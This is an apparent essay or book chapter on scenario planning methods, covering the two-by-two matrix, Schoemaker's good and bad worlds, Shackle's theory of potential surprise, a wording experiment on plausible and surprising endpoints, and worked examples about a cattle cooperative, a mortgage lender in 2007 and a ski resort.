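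Steak Nights begins with the discovery that brewery waste can feed the cells. By 2038 cultivated mince costs half as much as beef mince, and the burger chains switch within two years. A carcass yields both mince and steak, so once the mince is worth little, the steak has to bring in nearly all the money. With no charge to pay, farmers can still make a living from customers who want a real steak at the weekend. They keep a third of the old herd and market the meat by breed and farm, which requires skilled butchers more than a fast production line.

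In Quiet Yards, the same cheap mince reaches a country that already has a small charge on cattle. Ministers had feared a revolt over food prices, but few people protest when they raise the charge to €300 in 2041, because the shops are full of cheap mince. Income from steak can't cover both the lost mince sales and the charge. Most members sell their land to forestry and solar companies, and by 2050 one small slaughterhouse serves the whole region.

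The large plant pays for itself only in Full Pens, the future most like the present. Refitting does fairly well in Thin Herds and Steak Nights, and loses less than the large plant in Quiet Yards. If parliament approves the charge, refitting is better whatever cultivated mince costs. The cooperative might therefore patch up its old buildings until parliament votes.

### Schoemaker's good and bad worlds

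The matrix leaves out most of what the team wrote down in stages two to four. In a 1995 article, Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher who had worked with Shell's planners, described a way to start that uses all of it. The team puts the good outcomes of every key uncertainty into one world and the bad outcomes into another, judging good and bad by their effect on its current strategy. For the cattle farmers, the good world has expensive cultivated meat, no charge, loyal beef eaters, plenty of workers at low wages and a rival plant that closes, and the bad world has the opposite of each.

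The team then checks whether the trends in each of these two draft worlds can coexist over the period, whether the outcomes fit together, and whether powerful people or organisations would put up with their position.

The farmers' good world fails the second check, because a rival is unlikely to close when cattle are plentiful and labour is cheap. Their bad world fails it too, because it has a shortage of slaughterhouse workers while slaughterhouses are laying people off. The good world may also fail the third check, since a government about to miss its methane targets would probably do something about the full pens. The team changes whatever doesn't fit, so the revised worlds are usually less purely good or bad. Schoemaker treats these as scenarios to learn from, which the team can research and revise before using any to make decisions.

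This procedure makes people think about how a large number of outcomes fit together, and the team doesn't have to vote early on which two uncertainties matter most. Its weakness is that the two starting worlds are opposite ends of a single scale from good to bad. Six uncertainties with two outcomes each have 64 combinations, and the team starts from only two. In the farmers' matrix, the all-good and all-bad corners are Full Pens and Quiet Yards. A team that started from those might never think of Steak Nights, in which the cooperative could survive by selling a different product. Schoemaker also accepted other starting points, including crossing the top two uncertainties.

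Planners once commonly wrote a best case, a worst case and a middle version. According to *The current state of scenario development*, they abandoned this because clients almost always picked the middle one and so missed the chance to consider a wider range of futures. Two revised worlds with no middle avoid that problem, but managers can still average the two in their heads. A related technique from the Stanford Research Institute in the 1970s usually added a fourth column for a future very different from the expected, best and worst ones.

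### Axes made of causes and axes made of consequences

The price of cultivated mince and the charge on cattle are both causes of what happens to the slaughterhouse. Planners can also use the consequences they care about as axes and then look for their causes. Climate researchers have tried both approaches.

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, published the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, which described four families of scenarios. The report crossed an axis from economic to environmental priorities with another from global to regional development. Both axes described causes of emissions. The report also found that very different societies could produce similar emissions and that similar societies could produce different ones, so contrasting causes did not guarantee contrasting climate problems.

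Researchers developed the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways in the 2010s to succeed earlier climate scenarios. The two axes are consequences of how a society develops: how hard it would be for the society to cut its emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a changed climate. The researchers put one pathway in each corner and a fifth in the middle, then asked what population, education, technology and government would put a society in each position.

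| Pathway | Cutting emissions | Adapting | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Easier | Easier | Clean technology, good schooling and less inequality |
| Regional Rivalry | Harder | Harder | Nationalism, slow technological progress and fast population growth in poor countries |
| Inequality | Easier | Harder | A rich elite has clean technology, but the poor majority has little protection |
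| Fossil-Fuelled Development | Harder | Easier | Fast growth on coal, oil and gas pays for strong defences |
| Middle of the Road | Medium | Medium | Past trends roughly continue |

The Inequality and Fossil-Fuelled Development pathways show the benefit of this design. A simple ranking from good to bad would probably have missed them, because each makes one problem easier and the other harder. The causes also differ widely across the pathways. In the original projections, world population in 2100 is about 7 billion under Sustainability and nearly 13 billion under Regional Rivalry.

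The basic pathways contain no new climate policy. Researchers add policies later and compare how hard it is for different societies to meet the same target. They could not make this comparison if policy were already one of the axes. When modellers tried to limit warming to about 1.5°C under Regional Rivalry, they could not do it in any of their models.

Axes made of consequences also have drawbacks. Several histories can lead to the same corner, but the set usually includes only one of them. The axes also suit people who care about those consequences. Someone studying the risk of war can borrow the five pathways, but they were not chosen to cover the range of possible wars. Consequences are also harder to monitor than causes. The cattle farmers can look up the price of cultivated mince every month, whereas judging how hard it is for a society to adapt requires combining many measurements.

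Working back from consequences may produce less predictable scenarios. Wright and colleagues argue that people who reason forwards from driving forces rely on familiar causes and current news, so their scenarios are plausible but not very surprising. The researchers' "backwards logic" method is meant to avoid this. Participants list the organisation's objectives, imagine extremely good and bad results for each, and then ask what could cause those results. Next they ask whether each result could plausibly be more extreme, and if they decide it couldn't, they have to write down why.

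The cattle farmers could start from a year in which their slaughterhouse handles no animals, then look for explanations. They might think of something else before cultivated meat, such as an outbreak of cattle disease, which could stop the slaughterhouse's work within weeks and was not on their list of driving forces.

### Hidden uncertainties and badly chosen endpoints

The most common complaint about the matrix is that its two axes hide everything else, such as disease. *The current state of scenario development* calls it almost impossible to capture future uncertainties fully in two dimensions. It adds that any technique based on known uncertainties may miss developments that nobody yet considers uncertain.

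How much harm it does to leave out an uncertainty depends on the decision. The farmers left out shoppers' willingness to eat cultivated meat, so people eat the cheap mince in both Steak Nights and Quiet Yards. If people refused it, members would go on selling beef much as they do in Full Pens or Thin Herds, so the set covers the resulting demand for slaughtering even though no scenario describes the refusal. The set doesn't cover a disease that empties every farm for two years and then passes. A large plant with heavy debts might not survive that, even in a world otherwise like Full Pens.

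Planners can fill such a gap by writing the missing event into one of the four stories, adding a fifth scenario, or drawing a second matrix. Other methods handle more than two uncertainties, but they produce far more combinations to sort through.

Defenders of the matrix answer that it is quick and that people will use it. Futuribles' *Scenario Building*, a short guide to the technique, praises its speed, its flexibility and the diversity of the groups that can take part. The guide goes too far when it adds that the matrix ensures a policy is robust, because a policy that works in all four corners can still fail due to a force on neither axis.

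The technique may also be harder than it looks. *The current state of scenario development* rates the difficulty of 23 techniques from 1 to 4, giving the matrix an average of 2.6 and morphological analysis, which handles many factors at once, only 2.3. These ratings are just its three authors' impressions, but they don't support choosing the matrix because it is easy.

Badly chosen endpoints cause a separate problem. UNDP tells teams to make endpoints clear and specific, then offers an axis for the pace of AI adoption that runs from "Rapid, equitable adoption" to "Slow, uneven adoption". This combines speed with fairness, so the axis has no place for rapid but uneven adoption, which many people worry about. The endpoints are also loaded, since nearly everyone would prefer the first. A team using this axis could easily conclude that faster adoption is fairer, when it had built that assumption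 into the axis.

The usual remedy is to put one quantity on each axis and state it in numbers or observable facts, as the cattle farmers did with prices. Fairness can then have its own axis or appear in the stories. Combining several quantities on one axis is defensible if the team has a reason to think they move together.

*Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (Dammers, van 't Klooster and colleagues, 2019) describes how Dutch planners made four scenarios for the North Sea by crossing slow and fast development with two kinds of policy. The government either continued its established policies or pursued policies that also contributed to the Paris climate goals and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The planners named the scenarios Slow Change, Rapid Development, Pragmatic Sustainability and Together Sustainable.

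The development axis combines population, the economy, technology, climate and more, so no scenario has a booming economy and a shrinking population. The policy axis is partly the government's own choice, and scenario writers usually try to keep such choices off the matrix. Dammers and colleagues reply that the public sector can seldom separate policy from outside conditions, because nobody can describe a country's economy without its economic policy. This is fair, and comparing policies was one purpose of the exercise. But the scenario names are hard to defend, because few officials would want to argue against a future called Together Sustainable.

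### One matrix, several readings

The study of Dutch futurists mentioned earlier found that even a team with good axes may disagree about what the matrix is for. Susan van 't Klooster and Marjolein van Asselt carried it out as part of wider fieldwork at Dutch planning agencies between 2001 and 2005, described in *Dealing with prognostic uncertainty* (van Asselt, Mesman and van 't Klooster, 2007). The two researchers attended work sessions, recorded and transcribed many meetings, collected emails and drafts, and showed some of their observations to the futurists for comment.

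The study found three uses of the axes, and cattle farmers who favour different ones could approve the same matrix but later disagree about the drafts. A member who treats the axes as a backbone expects them to hold the finished scenarios together, and would see a Steak Nights story that drifts away from cheap mince as a mistake. Someone who treats them as scaffolding would happily remove them once the stories can stand without them. A third member, who treats them as a foundation, would keep them in place but feel largely free to choose what to build on them.

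The fieldwork also shows that futurists can set aside an uncertainty before anyone draws an axis. In one discussion, a futurist said that the effects of pollution on health and ecosystems were poorly understood. A colleague replied that Europe had set a norm. When another accused the colleague of hiding behind the norm, the colleague agreed but said this was practical because it removed a very large uncertainty. Van Asselt and colleagues call this the "construction of solidity". They don't claim that Dutch practice is representative, but they doubt it is unusual. Their observations show that experienced professionals do these things, but not how often, or whether doing them makes the scenarios worse.

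The Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research, where the futurists worked, later merged into the agency that published the North Sea scenarios. The agency's guidance, which van 't Klooster co-wrote, lists the decisions a team has to make and what each one rules out, without trying to impose a single way of working.

Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, found that interpretations of the matrix vary significantly even among planners who all use intuitive logics. They contrast two interpretations, which their subtitle calls "grid" and "frames". One way to distinguish them is by whether the space between the corners means anything. On a grid it does, because the axes are scales, so a planner can mark where the world is today and track its movement. A charge of €150 per animal would lie halfway between Full Pens and Thin Herds. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways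 fit this reading, since only a grid has a middle where a fifth pathway can go.

If the corners are frames, each is a separate way of understanding the situation. In Full Pens a slaughterhouse is a factory that competes on cost, and in Steak Nights it is a workshop that competes on skill. A point halfway between them would help no one, and the prices matter mainly because they make each frame believable. This reading suits planners who, like Wack, want to change how managers see their business. A grid is more useful for testing a plan against stated conditions or deciding which figures to monitor.

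Ramirez and Wilkinson see advantages and drawbacks in both interpretations and want planners to choose between them explicitly. The best time to choose is before stage four, because the two interpretations need different endpoints. A grid needs endpoints on a common scale, far enough apart to include the values that matter, while frames need endpoints that differ in kind. If a team using frames has only written "high" and "low", it may end up with four stories about the same business with different sales figures.

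## What counts as an extreme

In stage four of the intuitive logics method, planners set each pair of endpoints at the most extreme outcomes they still find plausible. "Extreme" can mean at least six things, and planners who confuse them may think their scenarios cover dangerous futures when they cover only unfamiliar ones. One example, with illustrative figures, is a mortgage lender in early 2007 that has seen ten years of rising house prices and wants endpoints for prices in 2012.

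### Six notions that people confuse

Planners choose a value for each end of an axis so that they can write a scenario about it. The lender might choose a 30 percent fall in prices and a 60 percent rise, though prices could go further in either direction. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, give the example of a company that mines metals for electric cars. Its endpoints are annual sales of 20 million and 100 million cars, and interest rates of −2 and 15 percent. They treat such figures as rough stand-ins for "low" and "high".

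The tail of a probability distribution contains the outlying values that a model gives little probability, such as the lowest 1 percent. Where the tail begins depends on the model and the data. If the lender's analysts fit a model to ten years in which prices only rose, even a small fall may lie in the tail, and the model will assign almost no probability to a 50 percent fall.

A worst case is the outcome, among those a party considers, that would harm that party most. A mortgage lender's worst case is a large fall in house prices, but for a couple saving for their first flat it is a large rise. A worst case can also be quite likely. Someone who bets on heads in a coin toss has a one in two chance of losing.

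A wild card is an event that would change a great deal but that planners cannot foresee by tracing causes forward from the present. Wright and Goodwin describe workshops at a British defence company where participants sometimes proposed meteor strikes or alien invasions. They leave such events out of the scenarios because no chain of causes leads to them from today, and suggest listing them separately, as crisis managers do. Whether an event counts as a wild card depends on what the participants know. A meteor due to hit Earth in 2012 would already have been on its way in 2007, and an astronomer tracking it would have called it a predetermined element.

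An outcome is possible if nothing we know rules it out. A 95 percent fall in house prices is possible in this sense. Planners cannot prepare for every possible outcome, so possibility alone is a poor guide to where an axis should end.

An outcome is surprising when it conflicts with what somebody expects, so the same outcome can surprise one person and not another. If prices stayed flat until 2012, the lender would be surprised, even though that outcome is far from either end of its axis. A low probability is not enough to make an outcome surprising. Any particular set of lottery numbers is very unlikely to be drawn, but hardly anyone is surprised by the set that wins.

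One outcome can fit several of these descriptions. In 2007, a 50% fall would have been a worst case for the lender, far out in the tail of its model, and very surprising to its staff, but it would have been the end of an axis only if the staff had chosen it as the endpoint.

### What "extreme yet plausible" asks for

Planners look for outcomes that are extreme but still plausible, so how far they go depends on what they take "plausible" to mean. Derbyshire and colleagues collect several definitions. One says a story is plausible if it fits what has happened before. Another treats the plausible as a wider category that includes everything probable. A 2022 review concluded that plausibility combines likelihood with a judgment of how good the supporting knowledge is.

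These definitions would give the lender different endpoints. If an outcome must resemble the past, the lender might stop at the largest price fall in its records, say 15 percent. If the outcome only needs a chain of causes that no participant can fault, the lender could go much further. Foreign investors might stop funding mortgages, leaving buyers unable to borrow. Builders would then lay off workers, who would fall behind on their mortgages, and the forced sales would push prices down again.

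Wright and Goodwin illustrate the problem with a set of scenarios in which economic growth runs from −1 to 4 percent, and ask how planners could be sure that this was the complete range. The backwards logic method described earlier at least gives planners a place to stop, and other people can check their written reasons for stopping there. But the method is limited to what planners can imagine, and people have trouble thinking of all the possible causes of a failure, a problem psychologists call "out of sight, out of mind".

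Some limit is still necessary. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, warns that very wide bounds make an analysis less credible, so policymakers may ignore it. If the lender's planners had used a 95 percent fall, its directors would probably have stopped reading.

### The 2025 wording experiment

Derbyshire and colleagues suspected that people interpret "plausible" as "probable", which would make the standard instruction too restrictive. In September 2021 they recruited 264 native English speakers with degrees through the online platform Prolific and briefly trained them in scenario planning.

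Each participant studied causal diagrams for two topics, Covid deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom. The Covid diagram had arrows leading from vaccine immunity and social contact to cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Each participant had a simple diagram for one topic and a complex one, with more forces and arrows, for the other. They saw a neutral version first, then one leading to a high outcome and one leading to a low outcome.

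The researchers also gave a baseline for August 2021, which was 2,989 deaths or a median house price of £264,244. They then asked for a high and a low value for deaths in February 2022 and for house prices in August 2022. Depending on the group, they asked for a "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" value. The table gives the average answers.

| Wording | Diagram | Low house price | High house price | House price range | Range of Covid deaths |
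|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | Simple | £191,525 | £365,776 | £174,251 | 39,935 |
| Surprising | Complex | £190,830 | £403,449 | £212,619 | 10,120 |
| Plausible | Simple | £215,673 | £315,797 | £100,123 | 4,032 |
| Plausible | Complex | £227,883 | £310,740 | £82,857 | 10,739 |
| Probable | Simple | £232,517 | £298,930 | £66,413 | 5,123 |
| Probable | Complex | £230,608 | £315,986 | £85,378 | 5,172 |

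The published tables label the low and high columns as differences from the baseline, but the figures appear to be the estimates themselves. If the low figure of £191,525 were a difference, the low house price would be only about £73,000. The house price ranges are also correct only if they are calculated as the high column minus the low column.

The effect is clear for house prices. With the simple diagram, the average range was about £174,000 under "surprising", £100,000 under "plausible" and £66,000 under "probable". The average low was 28 percent below the baseline for "surprising", 18 percent for "plausible" and 12 percent for "probable". Diagram complexity made no detectable difference, although the researchers had expected complex diagrams to produce wider ranges.

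The Covid results are much weaker. With the simple diagram, the "surprising" range was about ten times as wide as the "plausible" one, but with the complex diagram it was slightly narrower. In the group with the simple diagram and the word "surprising", the standard deviation was about 124,000 deaths, three times the average, so a few people must have given huge numbers. If that group had 44 members (a sixth of the sample), a single answer of 800,000 would have raised its average by about 18,000. Comparing medians would show whether the wording affected the typical participant's answer.

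The p-values for comparisons between pairs of wordings look one-tailed, which means they count only differences in the predicted direction. The researchers did predict the direction, but they had planned their sample size around a two-tailed test. If the p-values are doubled to make them two-tailed, the effect of "surprising" on the house price question is still significant. The p-value for the difference between "surprising" and "plausible" on the Covid question rises from 0.03 to about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

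Derbyshire and colleagues also conclude that people understand "plausible" and "probable" in much the same way. The two words produced similar ranges in most comparisons, which partly supports this conclusion. But in a questionnaire at the end, participants rated eleven statements about what makes an outcome surprising, plausible or probable, depending on their group. In the "surprising" group, the statements about plausibility and probability clustered together. In the other two groups, statements about coherent causes and a compelling story largely separated from those about likelihood and strong evidence. Many participants could apparently tell the two ideas apart but still gave similar numbers.

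A bigger limitation for workshops is that the requests did not use the word "extreme". Participants gave "a plausible high value", whereas stage four calls for the most extreme outcome that is still plausible. The word "extreme" might widen the range by itself, and the experiment can't show whether adding "surprising" would widen it further.

The participants were also not experts in either topic and worked alone for about twenty minutes. A real exercise can take a group several days, and colleagues may talk someone out of an extreme value. The researchers measured how wide the ranges were, but not whether the extra width was useful or led to better decisions. Still, a team can easily ask for both kinds of value and discuss the gap between them.

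### Shackle's theory of potential surprise

The idea of using surprise to explore the future goes back to the British economist G. L. S. Shackle, who set out his theory of potential surprise in the 1940s and 1950s. Shackle was interested in what he called crucial decisions, which change circumstances so much that nobody can make the same choice again. A company can't build a refinery a thousand times to see how often it makes a profit. Shackle therefore thought frequency-based probabilities were no help, and looked for another way to grade possible outcomes.

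In Shackle's method, you rate how surprised you would be if an outcome occurred while you still saw the world as you do now. If you see no obstacles to the outcome, its potential surprise is zero. If you consider it impossible, its potential surprise is the maximum, say 10. Someone who gives an outcome an 8 should be able to name the obstacles.

Shackle's grades of potential surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total. Before a die is thrown, each of the six faces has a potential surprise of zero, because none would be surprising. "Not a six" also has a potential surprise of zero, so the scale doesn't distinguish a one-in-six chance from a five-in-six chance. That would be a serious defect for betting on dice, where the odds are known, but Shackle intended the scale for decisions where nobody knows them.

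The theory has a rule for outcomes that can come about in several ways:

surprise at *H* = min over *i* of max( *y*(*i*), *y*(*H* | *i*) )

Here *H* is the outcome, *i* stands for each possible answer to an earlier question, *y*(*i*) is the surprise at that answer, and *y*(*H* | *i*) is the surprise at *H* if that answer proves true. Suppose the lender's staff consider how house prices could fall by half, and that the three rows below cover everything that could happen to lending.

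| What happens to lending | Surprise at this | Surprise at the price fall if this happens | Greater of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| It continues as now | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Banks tighten their terms | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Foreign funding dries up | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The potential surprise of the price fall is 5, the smallest number in the last column. An outcome is as surprising as the most surprising step on the least surprising route to it. A team that had considered only the first row would have given the fall a 9.

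The rule understates how surprising long stories are. A chain of five events, each with a surprise of 3 once the previous one has happened, has a surprise of only 3. If each event instead had a probability of one half given the previous one, the whole chain would have a probability of about 3 percent. People already make this mistake. Wright and Goodwin point out that people judge a causal chain of events more likely than the probabilities of its parts would justify.

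Shackle had little influence on scenario planning. Yet according to Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, he wrote to Shell's chief economist, Michael Jefferson, of an "essential unity" between his ideas and the company's scenarios. Shell's planners had their own reason for leaving probabilities out: they found that people lost interest in any scenario with a low probability, even if it could do great damage.

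### The "everything else" problem

The probabilities of rival outcomes must add up to 1, so anyone who assigns them needs a complete list. Suppose the lender gives 60 percent to continued growth, 30 percent to stagnation and 10 percent to a mild fall after interest rates rise. Then somebody thinks of a collapse in foreign funding and gives it 5 percent. The other three probabilities must then fall, for example to 57, 28.5 and 9.5 percent. On Shackle's scale, the team could give the new outcome a 5 without changing the other grades.

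The usual remedy for an incomplete list of scenarios is to add an "everything else" category at the start. In 1981 the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick proposed such a category in reply to an imagined critic who worried about scenarios nobody had thought of. As Derbyshire points out in a 2026 article, this leaves open how much probability the category should get, and people tend to give it too little. For example, someone asked for the chance of being late tomorrow will usually give a lower figure than the total of their separate estimates for being late because of oversleeping, heavy traffic or meeting a friend. If the category gets too little probability, each new scenario reduces the probability of those already on the list, and a dangerous one may end up with a figure so low that policymakers stop considering it.

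Shackle also had an "everything else" category, which he called the residual hypothesis. His rules require at least one outcome in a complete list to have a potential surprise of zero, but the residual can be that outcome. A planner can therefore say that it would be no surprise if something nobody has thought of happened, even if every future the planner has named would be at least a little surprising.

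Derbyshire notes that Bayesians might reply that they don't need repeated trials. They treat a probability as a person's degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in, so they can apply probabilities to a unique decision. Derbyshire answers with an example from Feduzi and Runde, in which a woman drawing balls from an urn believes it contains only red and black ones, then draws a yellow one. She had given yellow a probability of zero, which Bayesian updating can never raise, so she has to start again with a new list of possible colors.

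A careful Bayesian would have given a third colour some probability from the start. The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical impossibilities and certainties, which he called Cromwell's rule after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Suppose the woman begins with a 2 percent chance that the urn holds a third colour, assumes that one ball in ten would have it, and puts each ball back after drawing it. After twenty red and black draws, the chance has dropped to about 0.25 percent. When the yellow ball appears, the chance rises to 100 percent and she can carry on. Derbyshire mentions Cromwell's rule only in a note, although it deals with much of the urn example.

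It does not remove the difficulty for planners. The woman had to say how common the third colour would be if it existed. To update "everything else" in the same way, the lender would have to say how likely this month's news would be if the future held something nobody had thought of, and any figure would be close to a guess.

Bayesians can also point out that some lists of outcomes are complete. House prices in 2012 will either be at least 30 percent lower than in 2007 or they will not, and the lender can give the first outcome a 4 percent chance without listing all its causes. The "everything else" problem is therefore worse for the stories behind an endpoint than for a numerical endpoint. Derbyshire largely accepts this for single events, but objects that such a probability still depends on what people know now, whereas Shackle wanted them to imagine what they don't know. This objection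 is weak because Shackle's question also asks people to judge from their present view of the world. A scale of surprise makes it easier to add a new possibility, but only after somebody has thought of it.

### One best and one worst outcome

Shackle also thought that once people have graded the outcomes, they choose by focusing on one possible gain and one possible loss for each option, rather than averaging over everything that could happen. He called these focus outcomes. They are the gain and the loss that stand out most, given both their size and how surprising they would be.

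Derbyshire's 2026 article gives the example of an entrepreneur who could invest $5,000. The most striking loss is $10,000, with a potential surprise of about 3 out of 10, and the most striking gain is $25,000, with a potential surprise of about 4. The entrepreneur finds the most striking loss and gain for every other investment, then uses personal taste to pick the one whose gain best makes up for its loss.

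The theory has no fixed formula because people differ in how striking they find an outcome, but a simple one illustrates the idea. Suppose the entrepreneur's attention to a loss is proportional to its size × (10 − its surprise). A $4,000 loss with no surprise scores 40,000, the $10,000 loss with a surprise of 3 scores 70,000, and a $20,000 loss with a surprise of 7 scores 60,000. The entrepreneur focuses on the $10,000 loss because it is much larger than the first and much easier to believe than the third.

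The focus loss is therefore not the largest possible loss, or even the largest the entrepreneur takes seriously. Derbyshire obscures this by describing the focus loss as one the entrepreneur believes cannot be exceeded. Anyone who used focus outcomes as stress tests would miss the $20,000 loss, which might be the one that causes bankruptcy.

The theory also ignores every outcome between the two it uses. If two investments had the same focus gain and focus loss, it would rank them equally even if one nearly always made money and the other nearly always lost it. Shackle's defenders can reply that "nearly always" has no meaning for a choice that someone makes once. This reply is convincing for an unprecedented decision but less so for a mortgage lender, which has thousands of past loans to study.

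Comparing a gain with a loss is also harder when they are measured in different units. Derbyshire suggests that the theory might have led the British government to impose a strict quarantine as soon as Covid arrived, by drawing attention to the worst outcome. But ministers were probably also thinking about the economy, and a deep recession could have been just as striking to them. Derbyshire proposes ranking the objectives and considering the options against each in turn, but decision-makers still have to choose the ranking, which is the hardest judgment.

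Derbyshire's 2017 article compares focus outcomes to the endpoints that planners set in stage four. Both direct attention to extremes. However, planners choose endpoints for an outside force, usually before they look at their options, while a focus outcome belongs to a particular option. In the cattle farmers' example, a charge of €300 per animal is an endpoint. The focus loss of building the large slaughterhouse might be its bankruptcy, which the farmers can find only by testing the plan against the scenario.

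### A bank's scenarios in 2007

*The Backwards Logic Method of Constructing Extreme Scenarios* (Wright and Cairns, 2011) reports that participants in a retail bank's 2007 scenario workshop did not consider a housing crash like the one that followed in the United States and then in much of Europe. At the time, house prices had risen for so long that they seemed certain to keep rising.

Rewording stage four to ask for "surprising" values would not help a team that takes rising house prices for granted. The team builds rising prices into every scenario, so it may never ask how far they could fall. Wright and Cairns recommend backwards logic instead. If the bank had started from a year in which it was close to failure, falling house prices would have been an obvious cause to consider.

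Ulster Bank, which operated on both sides of the Irish border, did consider a fall in house prices but underestimated it. The Irish Times reports that an internal review in April 2007 put the worst case at about 20 percent. The average family home went on to lose more than half its value. In the wording experiment, the average "surprising" low for house prices was 28 percent below the baseline with either diagram. That is more extreme than Ulster Bank's worst case but only about half the actual fall in Ireland, although the participants were looking just one year ahead.

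The bank's analysts had identified the causes in their review, which listed rising unemployment, higher interest rates, weaker global growth and job losses in construction. Shackle's rule would have given them a reason to question the 20 percent figure. If none of those events would have been very surprising, and a collapse in prices would not have been very surprising once they had happened together, then the collapse itself could not have been very surprising. The analysts would have had to say which step they found so hard to believe.

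In the summer of 2007 Morgan Kelly, an Irish professor, predicted a fall of between 40 and 60 percent in Irish house prices, so at least one person found such an outcome easy to believe at the time. Planners don't have to believe a forecast to use it as an endpoint. Kelly is easy to pick out with hindsight, and banks can't treat every pessimistic forecast as the likely outcome, but Ulster Bank could have kept 20 percent as its own estimate and still worked out what a fall of 50 percent would do to its loans.

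## Arguments for and against building on extremes

A more extreme endpoint would have helped Ulster Bank, but a scenario set has room for only a few futures, so each extreme takes the place of a more ordinary one. Advocates argue that extremes cover everything in between, correct overconfidence, include the outcomes that matter most and make differences easy to see.

The examples below concern a ski resort that is deciding what to build for the winters of the 2050s. The figures are illustrative.

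### Whether the ends cover the middle

The resort could have from 2 to 14 weeks of snow each winter. Its planners can't write a scenario for every number, so they write one for 2 weeks and one for 14. They argue that if a plan works in both, it will work for everything in between.

This follows if two things are true. The real number of weeks must lie between the ends, and the plan must never do worse between the ends than it does at the worse end. The second condition holds whenever the plan's performance has no dip in the middle. As snow increases, performance may rise all the way, fall all the way, stay level, or climb to a peak and then decline. From any point on such a curve, there is at least one direction in which performance never improves before the end of the axis. If *f*(*x*) is the plan's payoff with *x* weeks of snow, then

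*f*(*x*) ≥ min( *f*(2), *f*(14) ) for every *x* from 2 to 14

The same reasoning works for a two-by-two matrix, for example one whose second axis is the price of flights to the nearest airport. From any point inside the square, we can move along the snow axis, in a direction in which performance never improves, until we reach an edge. We can then do the same along the flight axis until we reach a corner. The plan does no better at this corner than at the starting point, so a plan that survives all four corners survives the whole square. This requires that performance has no dip along either axis at any value of the other. Checking for dips only along the edges is not enough, because a plan can do well along all four edges and still fail in the centre.

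Some sensible plans do have a dip. The resort is considering three:

| Plan | 2 weeks of snow | 8 weeks | 14 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch between skiing and hiking | 10 | −5 | 10 |
| Keep only the beginners' slope | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Keep the beginners' slope and buy snow cannons | 3 | 9 | 3 |

Under the first plan, skiers fill the hotels in a snowy winter. In a winter with hardly any snow, the resort shuts the lifts and hikers come instead. In a winter with 8 weeks of snow, the snow comes and goes, so the resort pays staff for both businesses while skiers and hikers book elsewhere. Planners who tested only the two extremes would choose this plan, although it is the only one of the three that can lose money.

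The other two plans have no dip, so the ends show the worst that either can do. But the ends also make the snow cannons look like a waste of money, because the cannons can't make snow in a very warm winter and nobody needs them in a very cold one. With 8 weeks of snow, they more than double the payoff. Even when testing the ends reliably shows whether a plan survives, it can be a poor way to choose between plans that do.

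Planners can look for the causes of dips. One is a plan that switches between two ways of working, as the resort's does. Another is outside help that arrives only in a disaster, such as government compensation for a winter without snow but not for a bad one. Adding a midpoint to each axis would reveal the dip in the table, but planners would have to test nine combinations instead of four. A narrower dip could still fall between the tested points, though planners with a computer model can search the whole range for failures.

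A single figure for the 2050s also doesn't show the path that leads to it. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes seven new scenarios for climate models. In one, emissions stay high until around the middle of the century, then fall fast enough for net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero by 2100. A power company that could cope with lasting high emissions or with early cuts might go bankrupt in this scenario if governments let it build coal plants until 2050 and then closed them.

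Moving the ends of an axis outwards makes the actual outcome more likely to fall between them, but it also widens the range that nobody has tested.

### Whether extremes correct overconfidence

People who forecast a quantity tend to give too narrow a range. If working through extreme scenarios makes them widen it, their plans should allow for more of what could happen.

There is good reason to expect overconfidence in long-range planning. Wright and Goodwin point out that weather forecasters judge probabilities very well, perhaps because they soon find out whether they were right. A resort manager choosing lifts for the 2050s gets no such feedback. Past success can make overconfidence worse. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment from 2000 in which Audia and colleagues gave two groups the same business task.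 One group saw figures showing that the organisation had done well, and the other that it had done badly. The results supported the idea that past success blinds managers to the need for a new strategy when conditions change.

It is less clear that scenarios help. Researchers can test this by asking people for a confidence range, such as the lowest and highest number of snowy weeks they are 90 percent sure the true figure will fall between. According to Derbyshire and colleagues, Paul Schoemaker proposed in 1993 that scenario planning works by widening such ranges, and explained this finding by the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be likelier than one of them alone. For example, a winter with 2 weeks of snow may seem less likely than a winter in which the storms move north, rain strips the slopes in January and the resort gets 2 weeks of snow, though the second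 is only one of the ways the first could happen. On Schoemaker's account, this bias offsets the one that made people's ranges too narrow, because the story makes the extreme seem likelier than it should and people widen their range to include it.

However, Wright and Goodwin cite Kuhn and Sniezek's 1996 study for the view that building scenarios can make people more confident, without good reason, that they can anticipate the future. Both results could be right, because the width of a range and a feeling of confidence are different measurements. Someone might widen an estimate from 6–12 weeks to 3–14 weeks and also become more confident that they had thought of everything. Scenarios would then improve people's estimates but make them less willing to question those estimates.

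Later experiments have not supported Schoemaker's explanation. In 2015 Phadnis and colleagues ran three, using a different scenario process that still involved writing narratives, and did not reproduce the effect. Derbyshire and colleagues tried a similar experiment and did not reproduce it either. They conclude that scenario planning may not work through the conjunction fallacy. But in the same article they agree with writers who hold that a study using different methods can't really fail to replicate an earlier one, because the context has changed. That is hard to reconcile with counting the failures as evidence. The failures do seem informative, since a workshop can't rely on an effect that disappears when researchers alter the procedure. Scenarios could still widen ranges in some other way, such as by reminding people of causes they had forgotten.

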